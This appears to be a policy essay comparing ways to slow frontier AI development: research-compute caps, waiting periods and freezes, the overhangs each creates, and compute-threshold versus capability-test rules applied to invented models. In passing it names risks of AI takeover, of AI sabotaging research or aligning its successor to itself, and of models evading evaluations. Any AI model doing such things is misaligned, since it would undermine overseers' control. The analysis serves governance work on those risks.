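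To discourage misclassification, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description. The disclosures could begin as part of a company's SB 53 framework and later move into its financial reports, where false statements have more serious legal consequences.

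An earlier version of the plan avoids some of the sorting. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and at least 25 percent to safety research whose code and outputs they publish. A company has little reason to do secret capabilities work as part of research that its rivals can read. The two minimums leave at most 5 percent for everything else, compared with the 15 percent that the group proposed in November.

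### The estimate of a one-year delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) by a year. The estimate depends on the early start, companies keeping to the cap, and how closely progress follows research compute.

In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities work takes 66 percent of all compute, including the customer traffic used for training. A 15 percent cap would cut the compute for capabilities work by more than three quarters. If the company's total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for the world, 15 percent of next year's total would be nearly as much as 66 percent of this year's. The cap would therefore set capabilities work back by about a year, which is consistent with the estimate. The company could still increase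 its capabilities work every year by buying more chips, provided it also served more customers or did more safety work.

The effect on speed is less certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If labour stayed the same, cutting research compute from 66 to 15 percent would slow progress to about half its former speed. But AI systems that do research also run on the capped compute. If AI did all the research and its labour fell in proportion to the compute, progress would slow to less than a quarter of its former speed.

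Tadepalli uses the model to question METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent and concludes that the evidence favours limits on research compute. This conclusion requires chips to remain a bottleneck even when ideas and code are easy to produce, but AI can still be important.

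*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the baseline, using customers' compute for early safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research came within one percentage point of these results. On these figures, a regulator could get nearly all of the benefit without slowing capabilities research. However, the regulator in the model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the comparison leaves out long slowdowns. All the gains also depend on safety research turning compute into safety, and someone who doubts that it can do so quickly will put more weight on giving it time.

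Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. Their cap also needs a starting condition and a size threshold, since a young company with few customers may spend nearly all its compute on research. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and tighten or loosen the shares accordingly. Capability would then determine how strict the limit is, but individual models would not be tested against a fixed threshold.

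### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but delays its use in research on the next one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Under a lag, researchers may use only models trained at least a set time ago, or models no more capable than those the company had trained by then. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a chosen capability level, however old it is.

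The proposed lengths differ enormously. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law, and Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months. Lifland's group has estimated the effects of the two shorter ones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
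| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland generously assumed that the longer period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. The later milestone is delayed more because the delays accumulate from one generation to the next.

Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plan, supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day periods add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would probably be shorter because Anthropic can keep working with its previous models in the meantime. Häggström would stop development altogether, so even 90 days per generation would be a small concession to that view.

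The effect of a lag depends on which models trigger it as well as how long it lasts. If Amodei's version covered only models that gained at least five points on a capability index, a company could make five updates of four points each and gain 20 points without waiting. A lag based on a model's age prevents this because every update counts as a new model, but it also delays harmless updates, such as a fix that makes a model better at following instructions.

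A waiting period gives the company and its embedded evaluators time to test a model before it can influence its successor. Lifland and colleagues add that waiting delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks the combined measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. The measures could supply the numerical threshold that the period lacks, and a high evasion score would be a good reason to extend the period.

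A waiting period needs nearly as much auditing as a research cap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. To know that a new model is not helping with research, an auditor has to know what all the chips are doing. elifland and romeo consider research caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research at once while the lag has more lasting benefits.

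Neither limit stops a particular training run. A company under a 15 percent cap could put its whole research allowance into one very large model. Under a waiting period, it could start training a successor the day after finishing the current model, as long as it used older models for the research. Both limits slow the arrival of dangerous models, but a government that wants to prevent a particular model still needs a trigger that applies before training starts.

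### What accumulates under each limit

A loss limit is not the only kind that creates an overhang. What accumulates depends on what the rule restricts:

| Limit | What builds up | What can happen when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Chips | A much larger run, with the best methods found in the meantime |
| Pretraining loss | Better pretraining methods, unused at full scale | A sudden fall in loss, followed by new gains from RL |
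| Share of compute for research | Chips that are serving customers | The company moves them back to research |
| Waiting period or freeze | Finished models that researchers may not use | A stronger model starts work on its successor |

Under a capability limit, developers can accumulate both chips and methods, because they may be able to build a stronger model but not be allowed to. Larsen and colleagues expect somewhat less overhang from Pachocki's loss limit than from a cap on general capability, because companies could still use their gains from RL. Stored methods are a particular concern because stolen ideas are easier to move than large numbers of chips.

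The size of the overhang also differs between rules. If the world's AI compute grew 4.1-fold a year, a two-year cap on training runs could leave enough chips for a run about 17 times as large as before. Ending a 15 percent research cap could more than quadruple a company's research compute, although customers would lose service they rely on. The overhang from a lag stays limited because each model becomes available in turn. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a 14-day lag holds back about half a point, a 90-day lag about 3.5 points and a nine-month lag about 10.5. At that pace, a freeze holds back another 14 points every year until someone lifts it.

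Whether the delay is worth the later jump depends on the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Suppose AI normally advances by one unit a month. A limit halves that rate for a year, and AI then advances by two units a month until it reaches the level it would have had without the limit. A model at level 10 arrives in month 14 instead of month 10, so if that level is dangerous, society has four more months to prepare. AI catches up in month 18, at level 18. If the danger begins there, the limit gives society no extra time, and the last steps come twice as fast as normal.

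In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would probably be a blunder because development may resume from a worse position, but is more open to pacing, which adjusts the speed of development to how well institutions are coping. Larsen and colleagues point out that a jump may never happen if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually. In the example, raising the permitted speed from half to normal would keep the delay and avoid the period of double speed, but somebody would have to enforce the limit after it had become most tempting to break.

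### Four rules applied to three models

The following comparison uses invented models with scores on a capability index like Anthropic's, and assumes that serious danger starts at a score of 200.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's previous best score | Score if trained | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large but modest | 3 × 10^26 | 160 | 165 | No |
| Efficient frontier model | 6 × 10^25 | 190 | 203 | Yes |
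| Small distilled model | 6 × 10^24 | 130 | 201 | Yes |

The first two have real counterparts in Grok 3 and some of the 2026 Claude models. The distilled model was trained on the outputs of another company's model, which scored 205 and was on sale with safeguards that the distilled model lacks.

The two compute rules forbid any run above their threshold. The capability rule requires every developer to test every finished model before using it. If a model scores 200 or more, the developer may not use it or train a successor until its safeguards are adequate.

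The two-stage rule applies to planned runs above 10^25 FLOP. Before the run, the developer adds an allowance of 16 points to its previous best score. If the total is 200 or more, the run has to wait for better safeguards. If not, the run may go ahead, and the developer tests the finished model before using it.

| Rule | Very large but modest | Efficient frontier model | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
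| 10^26 rule | Stopped before training: false alarm | Allowed: dangerous model missed | Allowed: dangerous model missed |
| 10^25 rule | Stopped before training: false alarm | Stopped before training: correct | Allowed: dangerous model missed |
| Capability rule | Tested after training and allowed: correct | Caught after training: late | Caught after training: late |
| Two-stage rule | Checked before and after training, then allowed: correct | Stopped before training: correct | Allowed: dangerous model missed |

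Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 covers the efficient model but still restricts the developer of the large harmless one. The capability rule correctly identifies which models are dangerous, but it applies only once their parameters exist, and it depends on every small developer running good tests.

The two-stage rule does best with the two larger models, partly because of the numbers chosen. If the modest model's developer had previously scored 186, the total would have been 202, and the rule would have stopped a harmless run. If the efficient model's developer had previously scored only 180, the total would have been 196, the run would have gone ahead, and the tests would have caught the model only after training.

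Legislators could require tests of any model trained largely on the outputs of a model that scored 200 or more. This would catch the distilled model, but only after training, and only if its developer or the seller of the teacher model reported the connection. The 16-point allowance would not have helped even if the rule had covered the training run, because learning from another company's model raised the developer's score by 71 points.

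Better algorithms would also weaken the two-stage rule's first filter. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match the efficient frontier model with less than 10^25 FLOP in under two years, or in a little over nine months if efficiency grew tenfold a year. The filter would then miss the new model unless the regulator lowered the threshold. A rule covering every developer whose research spending exceeds a set amount would keep most frontier companies in scope without that adjustment, but it would still exempt a small company training on a stronger model's outputs.
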